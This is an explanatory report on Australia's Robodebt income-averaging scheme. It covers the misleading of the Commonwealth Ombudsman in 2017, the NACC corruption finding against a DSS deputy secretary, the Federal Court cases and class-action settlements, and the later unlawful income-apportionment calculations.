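While these safeguards were still new, Parliament began amending the ART's procedures to get through cases faster. The backlog comes mainly from immigration cases. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the Department of Home Affairs accounted for 59,949 of the 66,509 unresolved cases involving the four agencies at the end of May 2024, and its cases took a median of 127 weeks. Services Australia had 2,484 unresolved cases, with a median of 16 weeks.

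On 5 February 2026, Parliament passed the Administrative Review Tribunal and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2025. The law firm Hall & Wilcox's *No hearing?* (2026) explains that the changes let the ART decide cases from documents alone, without an oral hearing, in more circumstances, and create a separate paper-based procedure for certain migration decisions.

The government argues that many people wait too long and that the Tribunal should not spend the same effort on every application. *New laws give ART greater flexibility to decide cases without hearings* (Robbie, 2026) reports that the law aims to make decisions faster and cheaper while still letting applicants present their case fully. According to *Parliament backs tribunal changes as advocates warn of higher risk of wrong* (The Indian Sun, 2026), the Asylum Seeker Resource Centre, which gives legal help to refugees, warned that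 the law would reduce access to justice. Advocates feared more wrong decisions in asylum cases, where an error can send someone back to danger.

For welfare debts, the risk is less obvious. A member who knew what to look for could often have spotted averaging in the file, because the same income appeared fortnight after fortnight. But an applicant who did not understand the calculation might not have thought to write that she had lost her job in December. At a hearing, a member could ask her when she had worked.

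A second bill, the Administrative and Judicial Review Legislation Amendment Bill 2026, would let registrars, who are Tribunal staff, not members, dismiss applications. Having staff dismiss cases that cannot succeed would give members more time for the rest. But a registrar might dismiss a case that a member would have recognised as part of a pattern. Robodebt produced so few appeals that dismissing even some of them early would have made the pattern harder to see.

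The Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, told a Senate inquiry into the bill that it recognised the pressures on the ART. Taylor (2026), in *Law Council of Australia notes equity issues in ART reform bill*, reports the Council's view that access to justice and procedural fairness matter as much as efficiency.

On 18 August 2026, the House of Representatives was still debating the bill at the second reading stage. In that debate, the opposition MP Wallace (2026, *Administrative and Judicial Review Legislation Amendment Bill 2026*) complained that Parliament was already repairing a tribunal that had cost about a billion dollars and was less than two years old.

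## How the Ombudsman was misled in 2017

Most people with an averaged debt never reached the Tribunal, but they could complain to the Commonwealth Ombudsman for free and without making a legal argument. Richard Glenn, a public servant, was acting Ombudsman from January to April 2017. His report, *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), counts 241 complaints about the online system in the three months to January 2017. The office later told Parliament that the total had reached 331 by the end of March.

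The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) later reconstructed his investigation from emails, meeting notes and the evidence of the officials involved.

### What the departments sent

On 22 December 2016, before the Ombudsman's office had announced anything, one of its investigators asked DHS how it had considered the new system's effect on the accuracy of debts. On 6 January, DHS officers demonstrated the system to Ombudsman staff. They said that DHS had automated the calculation without changing the method, and that averaging was not new. The Ombudsman staff asked which section of the Act allowed averaging.

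On 11 January, the office notified DHS, DSS and their ministers of an own-motion investigation, which an Ombudsman can open without a complaint.

On 23 January, DHS's chief counsel suggested that the department commission a legal review of the whole process. One of the open questions she listed was whether averaging was lawful when DHS had no other income information. The deputy secretary in charge of the scheme appears to have decided against a review. The legal advice DHS gave the Ombudsman covered the process but not how the system calculated income. Ombudsman staff noticed that the advice assumed that a person made each decision, and that DHS had no advice on a fully automated process.

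When the Ombudsman's office sent DHS an outline of its report on 30 January, a DHS manager saw "a great opportunity to effectively co-write the report". He reasoned that the office was short of time and could copy and paste whatever wording DHS supplied. A deputy secretary wanted to remove "problem areas", particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness.

DSS had more to hide, because its own staff had advised in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law. Its deputy secretary for social security policy, Serena Wilson, spoke to DHS on Sunday 15 January, the day before DSS first met the Ombudsman's staff. DHS told her that it used averaging "as a last resort". Before Robodebt, that phrase had meant that an officer used averaging only after investigating and finding no better evidence. DHS now applied it to people who had not answered a letter.

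Wilson asked for legal advice, but the request that reached the DSS lawyer did not mention that DHS had stopped seeking records from employers. The lawyer later told the royal commission that she had understood that the department needed a legal justification. On 24 January, she advised that averaging as a last resort was lawful, but stressed that this was general advice, given without knowing what information DHS used or for what period.

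On 19 February, the Ombudsman's office asked DSS for any legal advice it had received about averaging, "either in the past or in the context of" the online system. DSS staff disagreed about what this covered. One official thought the office wanted only advice about last-resort averaging, which would have excluded the 2014 advice. Two departmental lawyers thought it also wanted the 2014 advice, and he deferred to them. On the morning of 23 February, he drafted a reply attaching both the 2014 and 2017 advices. The reply DSS sent that afternoon included only the 2017 advice, which was favourable.

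The Ombudsman's office learned of the 2014 advice through the Department of Human Services (DHS), which had given it a February 2015 brief to ministers recording the view of the Department of Social Services (DSS) that the plan needed new legislation. On 24 February 2017, the office asked DSS for the advice and any related documents. DSS sent the advice on 1 March. It claimed that the advice had concerned a different proposal, that DHS had since adjusted the process to take account of DSS's concerns, and that DSS had then seen how the revised process would comply with the law.

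None of this was true. The plan had always given people a chance to respond before DHS averaged their income. DSS officials dropped their objection in March 2015 because they accepted, or stopped resisting, DHS's argument that averaging under the plan was no different in principle from the old practice of averaging as a last resort. DSS also did not send the Ombudsman the instructions its lawyer had worked from in 2014, which described substantially the same scheme.

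### The April report

By 10 March, the Ombudsman's staff had a draft report with an appendix on the law. The appendix described how averaging worked, identified its defects and concluded that the statute did not authorise it. The report Glenn published on 10 April did not include this analysis, and the NACC found no explanation for its removal.

The published report dealt mainly with how DHS treated people. Glenn found that the first letters were unclear, that staff could not always explain debts, and that DHS had tested and planned the project poorly. Many complainants had not realised that the system would average their income if they did not enter it fortnight by fortnight. DHS had also automatically charged the 10 per cent recovery fee to people who might never have received the first letter. After the office raised the problem, DHS stopped charging the fee automatically to people who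 responded.

Glenn made eight recommendations, including clearer warnings about averaging, more help for people who could not find old pay records, a review of some recovery fees, better support for vulnerable people, and an evaluation before DHS expanded the system. He did not examine the policy behind the scheme or the use of debt collectors.

Glenn wrote that he was satisfied the debts were accurate, based on what DHS knew when it made each decision. By that measure, the $2,893.80 debt in the earlier worked example was accurate, because DHS knew only the man's annual total. Glenn added that incomplete information could affect the amount of a debt, but he did not say whether the law allowed DHS to raise a debt on such information. His recommendation that DHS explain averaging more clearly did not settle whether averaging was lawful.

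Glenn also said there was confusion and inaccuracy in public statements by journalists and community organisations, and partly blamed DHS for not consulting them. In about 20 per cent of cases, DHS had found no debt after contacting the person. He said people had wrongly called this an error rate, since the manual process had produced a similar figure.

Even so, journalists found plenty of criticism in the report. The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017) quoted Glenn's observation that the project had "effectively shifted complex fact finding" from the department to the individual. The Register's *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt recovery system* (2017) reported that DHS had known averaging was risky, but also that the system could assess debts correctly.

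### How the report protected the scheme

The report gave ministers and officials something to cite against their critics. The Canberra Times quotes the royal commission's conclusion that the investigation "did more harm than good" and gave supporters of the scheme "a shield against criticism". The commission found that the report's silence on the law lent the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy". DHS had paused the online system in January to make improvements, and resumed it after the investigation. Averaging continued for more than two and a half years.

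Official accounts differ on what Glenn decided. The royal commission criticised him for not taking a position on whether the system was legal, but the NACC writes in its summary of events that he determined it was "operating consistently with legislative and policy requirements".

The office continued to treat Robodebt largely as a problem of administration. In July 2017, Louise Macleod, whose team had carried out the investigation, was due to speak at an administrative law conference on the investigation's lessons for digital transformation. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019), DHS had agreed to all eight recommendations, and a follow-up investigation published in April 2019 found "significant progress" in carrying them out. DHS was still raising debts based on averaged income at the time.

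### Why the office was exposed

The Ombudsman had legal power to demand documents, and the DSS lawyer reminded her colleagues that although the February request was informal, a formal notice would leave them few grounds to withhold anything. But investigators can only ask for documents if they have some idea that they exist. DSS staff decided what fell within the request, and the Ombudsman's office learned of DSS's objection only because DHS had passed on an old brief that mentioned it.

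The Ombudsman had no power to give orders, which made this worse. An Ombudsman who wants a department to change its letters and retrain its staff needs its cooperation, and so has a strong reason to share drafts and avoid conclusions the department will reject. DHS used its access to the drafts to argue for a milder report. DSS was responsible for social security law, so its assurance that the scheme had changed to meet DSS's own objections would have been hard to dismiss.

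### The finding against Serena Wilson

In March 2026, the NACC published its finding that Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading, or attempting to mislead, the Ombudsman. The royal commission had referred her to the NACC in 2023, along with five other people. The NACC upheld two of the allegations about her dealings with the Ombudsman and rejected two.

| Date in 2017 | Allegation | NACC's conclusion |
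|---|---|---|
| 16 January | Wilson hid the 2014 advice when she met Ombudsman staff | Rejected: the meeting was only to plan the investigation |
| 23 February | She left the 2014 advice out of the first reply | Upheld |
| 1 March | She withheld the instructions behind the 2014 advice | Rejected: she probably did not think about them |
| 1 March | She approved a false account of why DSS had changed its position | Upheld |

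The NACC decides on the balance of probabilities, not beyond reasonable doubt. It must be "reasonably satisfied", and it follows *Briginshaw v Briginshaw*, a 1938 High Court case under which a serious allegation needs stronger evidence than a minor one.

Wilson denied intending to mislead. She said that in February 2015 a DHS deputy secretary had assured her the revised plan would not use averaging, and that she had believed this until the call of 15 January 2017. She did not remember removing the 2014 advice from the reply, but conceded during the investigation that she probably had. She said that she had nothing to gain from misleading the Ombudsman, that she had previously opposed unlawful programs despite political pressure, and that she might not have read the second reply closely. Her lawyers added that she received hundreds of emails a day and was busy with the budget.

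The NACC accepted that DHS's assurance had convinced her in 2015, but not that she had stayed confident for nearly two years. Late in 2015, when a DSS colleague asked her whether they should warn the minister that the scheme might need legislation, she replied that "the Government wants to do it".

The missing advice alone would not have been enough for a finding. The NACC was inclined to believe that Wilson, who is not a lawyer, could have read the first request narrowly, as two of her staff had done. It changed its mind because the second reply contradicted her own evidence. If, as she said, she had approved the plan because DHS promised not to average incomes, she knew it was false to say that DSS had approved it because DHS had adjusted the process. She had almost three hours to consider the draft, and asked only for "smoothing" to be changed to "apportioning".

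Wilson's lawyers argued that the reply gave the department's collective understanding, as her staff had pieced it together, and not her personal recollection. The staff who wrote the reply had not worked on the proposal in early 2015 and may well have believed what they wrote. Wilson had negotiated with DHS over the proposal, so the NACC concluded that she must have recognised the account as false.

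The NACC's finding about her motive is less secure. It inferred that she feared blame for letting DSS approve the scheme without proper legal advice, partly because she cooperated calmly with DHS the day after she discovered the averaging. The NACC reasoned that an official who had really been deceived would have been outraged and reported it to her departmental secretary. Her lawyers called this an unproven assumption about how senior public servants behave. They had a point, since people may be slow to protest when they have only just learned something and have a meeting the next morning. But the case that she approved a reply she knew to be untrue does not depend on her motive.

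The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Wilson for prosecution because prosecutors could not use her key admissions to its investigators as evidence against her in a criminal court. The commission thought that, without those admissions, a jury could reasonably doubt that she had removed the advice or known that the second reply was misleading.

### The Ombudsman's own decisions

DSS's deception does not fully explain the April report. The Ombudsman had the 2014 advice from 1 March, six days after DSS first left it out and nearly six weeks before publication. The staff who wrote the draft appendix had DSS's false explanation and still concluded that averaging was unlawful. The NACC found that these staff saw how similar the two versions of the scheme were even without the missing instructions.

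Glenn told the royal commission that he could not reach a clear view on legality. He said his team was concerned but "couldn't land a crisp, contrary view", and that DHS staff were "highly invested" in defending the program (The New Daily, 2023). DSS's assurances may have added to his uncertainty. He accepted that his doubts should have led him to refer DHS to a tribunal (InDaily, *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry*, 2023).

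The royal commission criticised Glenn for taking none of the steps open to him to resolve the question of legality. It also found that he could have published the draft text on legality anyway. The second criticism is stronger because his view would not have been binding. He did not need to be certain before telling the public that his office had serious doubts and that a court or tribunal should settle them, but he included neither point in his report.

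AUSPUBLAW's *Beyond 'quiet criticism'* (2023) argues that the Ombudsman could have acted before anyone sued, but took a passive approach, so people with debts had to depend on the courts.

In an internal plan, included in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Documents released under the Freedom of Information Act 1982*, the office accepted the royal commission's two recommendations for new statutory duties and powers. It also asked for amendments to the Ombudsman Act and decided to advise the government to accept the commission's other recommendations about the office.

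### The duty to assist

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made five recommendations about the Ombudsman. The main one was to place a statutory duty on the heads of departments and agencies to ensure that their organisations use their best endeavours to assist an Ombudsman investigation, with a matching duty on individual public servants. The Commission also recommended giving the Ombudsman another power to obtain information, modelled on the Auditor-General's.

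The Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and key issues*, part of a Senate committee report, says the resulting bill covered both the Ombudsman and the Inspector-General of Taxation, who handles complaints about the tax office. Parliament passed the bill on 12 February 2025. According to The New Daily's *Stronger watchdog powers to prevent robodebt repeat* (2025), withholding reasonable facilities and assistance could now be an offence.

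The other three recommendations were that departmental lawyers oversee responses to own-motion investigations, that the Ombudsman keep a log of communications with the agency, and that the Ombudsman's powers of referral extend to the new Tribunal. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet told the NACC in February 2026 that the government had implemented all five, so the NACC made no recommendations of its own.

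A duty to assist would probably have helped the DSS staff who thought the 2014 advice should go to the Ombudsman. They could have told their superiors that the law required more than a narrow reading of the request. The duty would also have made it harder for DHS to offer process advice when investigators wanted to know whether the calculation was lawful. It would do less to stop someone who is prepared to lie. Giving false information to a Commonwealth body was already a crime in 2017, and the NACC could not refer Wilson for prosecution even after finding that she had done so.

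Oversight by lawyers would have addressed a weakness at DSS, where the lawyers recommended sending the Ombudsman both legal advices but left the decision to policy staff. But the same legal team had supplied the convenient advice of January 2017, so its oversight would not have been independent. The Ombudsman's log of what an agency sends also cannot show what officials deleted from a draft beforehand.

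None of the five recommendations requires an Ombudsman to publish doubts about whether a scheme is lawful, or to refer them to a tribunal. Glenn already had the option of referral to the old Tribunal and did not use it. The change to the referral powers carried that option over to the new Tribunal.

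## What the Federal Court cases settled and left undecided

By early 2019, DHS had been raising debts based on averaged income for more than three years, and no court had ruled on whether this was lawful. Each Tribunal decision bound DHS only in that applicant's case, and the Ombudsman could only make recommendations. Three Federal Court cases then ended averaging, but none produced a contested judgment on the scheme.

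### Masterton

In February 2019, Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded body that represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, began a case for Madeleine Masterton, a nurse. DHS had told her she owed about $4,000. After she sued, DHS recalculated the debt as zero.

An agency that finds a debt is wrong should cancel it, and Masterton no longer had to pay. But a federal court decides only real disputes about someone's rights or duties, and cancelling her debt ended the dispute. DHS could keep averaging other people's incomes and could end the next challenge the same way, by giving up one small debt.

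### Amato

Victoria Legal Aid sued again in June 2019, this time for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken to pay off a debt calculated by income averaging. Cancelling the debt and returning the money would not have entirely ended her case, because she could still claim interest for the time the government had held it.

While the case was under way in September, the Solicitor-General, who advises the government on its most important legal questions, concluded that averaging alone could not establish a debt. On 19 November, the government announced that it would stop raising debts this way.

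The Commonwealth consented to orders in Amato's favour on 27 November 2019. As the Federal Court of Australia recounted in 2021, it declared that the demand for payment "was not validly made". The official's information, based wholly or partly on averaging, was "not capable" of establishing that she owed the alleged amount under the Social Security Act 1991.

The words "not capable" in the declaration opened the error to judicial review. They meant that the official had nothing on which to base the opinion the Act required, and had not merely weighed the evidence badly.

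The declaration covered one demand to one person, and the judge made it without hearing opposing arguments. It also did not determine what Amato had been entitled to. Someone with an invalid averaged debt might still have been overpaid benefits, and the Commonwealth soon used that possibility to defend keeping the money it had collected from others.

### The class action

Gordon Legal, a Melbourne law firm, filed *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* on 19 November 2019, the day the government announced the end of averaging. A Federal Court class action includes everyone who fits the group's description unless they opt out. This one covered about 648,000 people, many of whom would never have sued alone.

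The firm charged nothing unless it won, and promised to pay the Commonwealth's costs if the court ordered the applicants to pay them. Murphy J, who heard the case, doubted that anyone could have brought it without these terms.

The applicants' two main claims were negligence and unjust enrichment, which would require the Commonwealth to return money it had no right to take. In its February 2020 defence, the Commonwealth no longer argued that averaging provided a legal basis for the debts, but it still denied that it had to return the money. It said it could keep whatever a person had in fact been overpaid, even if it had demanded the money by an invalid method.

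Murphy J thought this defence had poor prospects. The Commonwealth wanted to keep money it had obtained unlawfully because it believed the same people might owe it something. If they did, it could prove those debts properly and let people challenge them. It had filed no evidence that any class member other than the six applicants had such a debt.

On 29 May 2020, the Minister for Government Services, Stuart Robert, announced that the government would refund every repayment on an averaged debt. The refunds began in late July. Murphy J could not know why the government had changed its mind, but thought it open to infer that the class action had influenced the decision.

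The case settled on 16 November 2020, the first day of a two-week trial, and Murphy J approved the settlement in June 2021. Together with the earlier refund program, the government:

- withdrew about $1.763 billion in averaged debts
- promised to refund about $751 million that it had collected on them, of which it had repaid $723.7 million by April 2021
- paid a further $112 million, including $8.4 million for the applicants' legal costs up to the approval

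Refunds were already under way, so the $112 million mainly compensated people for the time they had gone without their money. At the court's usual interest rate for the period, about 5.5 per cent, interest on $721 million came to roughly $40 million for one year and $119 million for three. Murphy J therefore considered the settlement sum very favourable. After legal costs, it averaged less than $265 for each of the roughly 394,000 eligible people.

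The Commonwealth also consented to declarations that debts based solely on averaged tax data were invalid. Murphy J considered these useful in practice because the refund program was a "political promise" that a government could change. With the declarations, people the program missed could enforce their rights in court.

He called Robodebt "a shameful chapter" and "a massive failure of public administration". He wrote that it should have been obvious to senior officials and the responsible ministers that many people on benefits do not earn a steady income. He also criticised the "huge waste of public money" in identifying the debts, refunding them and paying compensation.

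### Questions that no judge answered

The Commonwealth settled without admitting liability. Murphy J assessed the strength of each claim to decide whether the settlement was fair, but said expressly that he was not ruling on any of them.

The negligence claim depended on whether the Commonwealth owed recipients a duty of care when it calculated and collected debts. No earlier case had recognised such a duty, and judges had refused to recognise related duties in social security cases, partly because people could seek review of decisions. In *Scott v Pedler* (2003), the judge treated the extensive system of merits review as a strong sign that Parliament did not intend people to sue for damages instead.

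Murphy J accepted that those cases concerned different duties, but still thought the applicants were unlikely to succeed. The reasoning in the earlier cases depends on review correcting mistakes, but DHS had kept the Tribunal's adverse rulings from correcting mistakes beyond the individual case. Because the case settled, no judge had to decide whether a review system should still protect an agency from a negligence claim when the agency had undermined that system in this way.

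The applicants also alleged that ministers and senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful. Murphy J thought that if they could prove this along with negligence, it would be "a paradigm case" for exemplary damages, which courts award to punish a defendant rather than to compensate the plaintiff. The court rejected their first attempt to add the allegation because it lacked detail, then allowed a revised version over the Commonwealth's opposition.

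Neither side planned to call the ministers or officials as witnesses, so the applicants had to rely on documents. Murphy J doubted that the document extracts in their written argument proved actual knowledge to the standard required for such a serious allegation. He wrote that, given a choice between a "stuff-up" and a conspiracy, one should usually choose the stuff-up.

The claim for distress faced a separate difficulty because Australian courts generally award negligence damages for a recognised psychiatric illness but not for ordinary anxiety or shame, and the applicants had expressly claimed only stress, anxiety and stigma. They relied on *Moore v Scenic Tours* (2020), in which the High Court allowed damages for disappointment after a company broke a contract. Those damages are available when the contract was meant to provide pleasure or relaxation, which is very different from a dispute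 over a welfare debt.

Murphy J assumed that the settlement would prevent class members from suing for psychiatric illness later, although the applicants had not claimed for it. He left the final decision to any court that might hear such a claim.

The refunds also did not settle whether people in Australia have a right to recover money they paid in response to an unlawful government demand. In *Woolwich* (1992), Britain's highest court recognised such a right for tax. Murphy J thought Australian courts would probably take the same approach, and saw little reason to treat welfare debts differently. But the High Court of Australia had never ruled on the question, so the next person with such a claim may have to argue it from the beginning.

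### New documents and a second settlement

The royal commission published its report in July 2023 and made thousands of documents public. According to the Federal Court of Australia, the Commonwealth had not produced many of them in the class action, so the applicants' lawyers did not have them when they agreed to the $112 million settlement.

In September 2024, long after the deadline, two class members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, applied for permission to appeal the 2021 approval of the settlement. They argued that a judge who had seen the new documents could not have considered the settlement reasonable. If the appeal succeeded, they wanted to pursue a claim of misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong involving the deliberate or reckless misuse of official power.

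To prove misfeasance, a plaintiff must show that a public officer did something beyond their power while purporting to carry out their duties. The officer must have known the act was unlawful, or been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The officer must also have intended harm, known it was likely, or been recklessly indifferent to the risk. The act must also have caused the plaintiff damage.

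Because it relied on recklessness, the new claim was potentially easier to prove than the allegation of actual knowledge in the first case. It also did not depend on a duty of care. It concerned five officials: the secretary, a deputy secretary, the chief counsel and a general manager of DHS, and a deputy secretary of DSS.

The parties agreed to settle at a mediation in July 2025, a month before the appeal hearing, and signed the settlement deed that September. The Commonwealth agreed to pay up to $548.5 million on top of the original $112 million. Of this additional amount, $475 million was for compensation, up to $60 million for administering the scheme and up to $13.5 million for legal costs. Any compensation money left over goes back to the Commonwealth.

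Beach J approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. He set aside the 2021 approval himself, with both sides' consent, so the appeal judges never decided whether the new evidence was enough to reopen a settlement. SBS News described the settlement as Australia's largest from a class action (*Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026).

The second settlement covers more people and more kinds of loss than the first:

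| Person's situation | 2021 settlement | 2026 settlement: fixed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Had an averaged debt and paid nothing | No payment | $1,000, with proof of loss |
| Had an averaged debt and paid some or all of it | Share based on the amount paid and the time without it | $1,750 |
| Paid more than DHS's later, valid calculation | Share based on the excess and the time without it | $1,750 |
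| Paid no more than DHS's later, valid calculation | No payment | $1,000, with proof of loss |
| Had a debt based only on their own records | No payment | No payment |
| Developed a psychiatric illness after a death to which a Robodebt materially contributed | Outside the class | None; individual assessment only |

People who qualify for a fixed payment can choose an individual assessment instead. This can cover further financial loss, up to $50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness, and up to $20,000 for other personal harm that followed from financial loss or physical injury. Aggravated damages, which compensate for harm made worse by the way a defendant behaved, have no cap. This settlement pays for some of the harm that the 2021 settlement left out, but does not establish that the law would have required it.

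When he approved the settlement, Beach J criticised those responsible more strongly than Murphy J had. He wrote that the scheme's authors and promoters had acted in "contumelious disregard of individual rights". He thought the Commonwealth could easily have been held responsible for any misfeasance by the officials, since they were doing their jobs and ministers had approved the program. He considered the case for misfeasance stronger from 2017, when the problems were apparent, than in 2015.

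But he also said that the tort is hard to prove, and that a trial would have depended mainly on what each official knew or thought. He drew on the royal commission's report, which he could consider when approving a settlement even though it was hearsay and opinion. The officials did not give evidence before him. His remarks are therefore not a finding of misfeasance, just as Murphy J's doubts were not a finding that officials had acted innocently.

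### Whether people have been paid

Beach J ordered the Commonwealth to transfer the $475 million to Gordon Legal, as administrator, within ten business days, but individuals had to wait longer. In September 2026, AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that about 125,000 people would share the money, with payments due before the end of the year. According to the estimate before the court in June, the administrator would finish the fixed payments by February 2027 and the individual claims by the end of July 2028.

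Parliament also had to prevent the compensation from reducing people's benefits or adding to their tax. The bill to do this passed the Senate on 17 September, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a website that tracks Parliament.

The payments will not reach everyone who might have qualified. The 2021 settlement did not require eligible people to register, but the second settlement did. About 116,000 people, roughly 34 per cent, had registered by the approval hearing. One objector argued that vulnerable people were the least likely to understand that they had to act. Beach J accepted that some might have struggled with the process, but thought the scheme's greater complexity justified registration. He did not treat the registration rate as a sign of support for the settlement or dissatisfaction with it.

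The fee of Omni Bridgeway, which financed the second round of litigation, is also in dispute. The company asked for $71.25 million, or 15 per cent of the compensation fund. Beach J allowed $35 million because it had invested only about $5.9 million, much of it after the successful mediation, when little risk was left. Caulfield (2026), in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, reported in August that the company was challenging the reduction. On the evidence before Beach J, even the full fee would not have reduced the fixed payments and would probably have had only a modest effect on individual claims.

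### Litigation as a check

Once someone brought a suitable case, litigation worked fairly quickly. The government abandoned averaging about nine months after Masterton sued, and began refunds eight months after Gordon Legal filed the class action. The Tribunal had been rejecting averaged debts for years without bringing about either change. Murphy J saw the class action as proof that such proceedings can give marginalised people "real, practical access to justice".

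But averaging had by then continued for more than four years. The average debt was far smaller than the likely cost of a Federal Court case, and a person who lost might also have to pay the Commonwealth's costs, so individuals had little financial reason to sue. The successful challenge required a legal aid body willing to bring a second case after the first had lost its purpose, and a client whose claim DHS could not easily extinguish. The class action then depended on a private firm prepared to risk its own money, and the attempt to reopen it on a commercial funder.

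Beach J accepted that the second round might not have happened without Omni Bridgeway. The company's counsel warned that halving its fee might make litigation funders unhappy. Beach J thought funders would understand the reduction once they read his reasons, because the case was unusual. If he is wrong, cases against the government on behalf of poor people may be harder to finance.

The courts also depended on the evidence the parties produced. The first class action settled after an extensive exchange of documents, and Murphy J believed that the lawyers were well informed. The royal commission, which could demand documents and question witnesses, then uncovered enough new material to support a second claim. The resulting settlement offered more than four times the compensation of the first, though it also covered people and losses that the first had excluded.

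The Commonwealth was the only defendant in the class action, so taxpayers bore the cost. Beach J saw a moral hazard in this kind of arrangement, because ministers and departments could take great risks with other people's lives while being shielded from the consequences. He thought automation magnified this hazard. In remarks he described as personal, he said that ministers must properly inform themselves about the technical and legal complexities of automated systems before subjecting the public to them.

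## A second unlawful calculation, and the law that validated it

Robodebt ended in refunds because the government conceded that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Services Australia and DSS later conceded that an older and far more widely used calculation was also unlawful. This time Parliament passed a law declaring the results valid, and without a federal bill of rights, people had little basis for challenging that law.

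### Splitting a payslip between fortnights

Until 7 December 2020, people on benefits had to report what they earned for the days they worked in each benefit fortnight. Employers' pay periods often overlapped two benefit fortnights, and many payslips gave only a total. When staff could not tell which days a person had worked, they used income apportionment, dividing the total by the number of days in the pay period and counting each day's share in the benefit fortnight where it fell. From 2003, section 1073B of the Social Security Act let staff spread earnings over the days of one benefit fortnight, but not across two.

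The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons in lawfulness* (Anderson, 2023) illustrates the effect with a casual worker whose payslip shows $1,400 for 14 days, half of them in one benefit fortnight and half in the next. She earned $1,120 in the first fortnight and $280 in the second, but apportionment gives her $100 a day, or $700 in each. The table adds an assumed full benefit of $560 a fortnight and the reduction rates from the earlier Robodebt example.

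| Benefit fortnight | Actual earnings | Benefit due | Apportioned earnings | Benefit as calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1,120 | $0.00 | $700 | $217.40 |
| Second | $280 | $469.40 | $700 | $217.40 |
| Total | $1,400 | $469.40 | $1,400 | $434.80 |

She reported correctly, but a review using apportionment would find that she owed $34.60. She actually earned more than enough in the first fortnight to reduce her benefit to zero, and apportionment moved part of those earnings into a fortnight when they still reduced her benefit.

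The error could also favour the recipient. Someone who earned $400 in the first fortnight and nothing in the second should lose $162.60 in benefit, but would lose only $96 if staff counted $200 in each fortnight.

Apportionment differed from Robodebt in using real payslips, usually covering between a week and a month, instead of annual tax totals. It was a rule that staff and their systems used to assess income, whereas under Robodebt a program raised debts with little human involvement. Spreading pay across fortnights was also lawful for people with regular hours and wages. Anderson concluded that the agencies had genuinely misunderstood the law, whereas officials had known that Robodebt needed new legislation.

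### The Ombudsman's two investigations

The agencies learned of the problem in October 2020, when Senator Rex Patrick questioned the calculations at a parliamentary hearing. In February 2021 the AAT sent two debts back for recalculation. Services Australia began pausing reviews of affected debts that July, but did not tell the Ombudsman's office about the legal problem until early 2023, although the office had been asking about complaints of delay since 2021.

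Anderson opened an investigation in March 2023 and used his power to demand information. Refusing such a demand without a reasonable excuse is an offence. The office's request to DSS in February 2017 had been informal. He found that staff had been apportioning income unlawfully since at least 2003, and DSS officials later traced the practice back to at least 1991.

He also criticised the agencies for taking too long to settle their legal position. Their lawyers still disagreed about how to recalculate the debts, and the Solicitor-General had declined to advise until they had tried to agree. Because the full report discussed confidential legal advice, Anderson published only a statement of his findings. Unlike the 2017 report on Robodebt, the statement said plainly that the calculation was unlawful.

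By August 2023, the agencies had paused 14,879 requests to review a debt, 6,654 requests to explain one, and about 87,000 potential debts. *Accountability in Action* (Anderson, 2023) reported that the affected reviews had been waiting 427 days on average, against a target of 49. One person said Services Australia had taken their tax refund while recovery of the debt was supposed to be on hold.

He suggested that the agencies consider waiving debts on a large scale instead of recalculating more than 100,000 of them. A waiver would not help people who had already repaid or had been underpaid, so he wanted remedies for them as well.

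Prosecutors had also relied on some of the calculations in criminal cases. In November 2023, two people convicted in cases involving apportionment were serving prison sentences. According to the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 16, 2025-26* (2025), a briefing for members of Parliament, prosecutors had withdrawn all active affected cases by early December. The government contacted 159 people whose prosecutions the practice had affected.

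### Millions of small debts

The cases on hold were a small part of the problem. The Senate Community Affairs Legislation Committee (2025), drawing on the government's explanatory memorandum and evidence from the agencies, put the number of potentially affected debts at about 5.5 million, totalling $4.4 billion and involving more than three million people. The average debt was 19 years old, and people had fully repaid about 97 per cent of the debts. The median debt was $330, according to the Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision*.

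To find out how large the errors were, Services Australia sampled 970 debts that involved wages. It found apportionment in 614 of them and had enough evidence to recalculate 410:

| Result of recalculation | Debts | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Debt too high | 264 | $194.11 |
| Debt too low | 119 | $179.80 |
| Government owed the person money | 15 | $105.36 owed |
| No change | 12 | None |

The Parliamentary Library objected that the sample was a tiny fraction of 5.5 million debts, but a well-chosen sample of a few hundred can give a fair picture of a very large group. A more serious weakness is that only about 5 per cent of the recalculations used records of the exact days worked. Most counted earnings in the fortnight when the employer paid them. The results therefore mainly compare one approximation with another, and do not show how far the original debts were from what people owed.

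### The Chaplin litigation

While the agencies worked out how to recalculate, the courts considered what to do when nobody knew which days a person had worked. Matthew Chaplin, a casual grocery worker, received $2,804.02 in youth allowance between July 2014 and June 2015. In October 2019, tax office information prompted DSS to send him a debt notice for $911.98.

Chaplin won at the first tier of the AAT, and DSS asked for a second review. In August 2024, a panel led by Kyrou held that he had earned each week's pay on the Sunday that ended his working week, and set the debt at $806.16. This was the ruling that DSS announced it would not follow.

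One payslip from the High Court of Australia's judgment shows what the parties disagreed about. Chaplin's employer paid him $473.55 on 14 August 2014 for work between Monday 4 August and Sunday 10 August. One benefit fortnight ended on Wednesday 6 August.

| Method | Counted in the fortnight ending 6 August | Counted in the fortnight starting 7 August |
|---|---|---|
| Chaplin's argument: ignore pay that officials cannot place | $0 | $0 |
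| AAT: the Sunday that ended the working week | $0 | $473.55 |
| DSS: the day he received the pay | $0 | $473.55 |
| Income apportionment | $202.95 | $270.60 |

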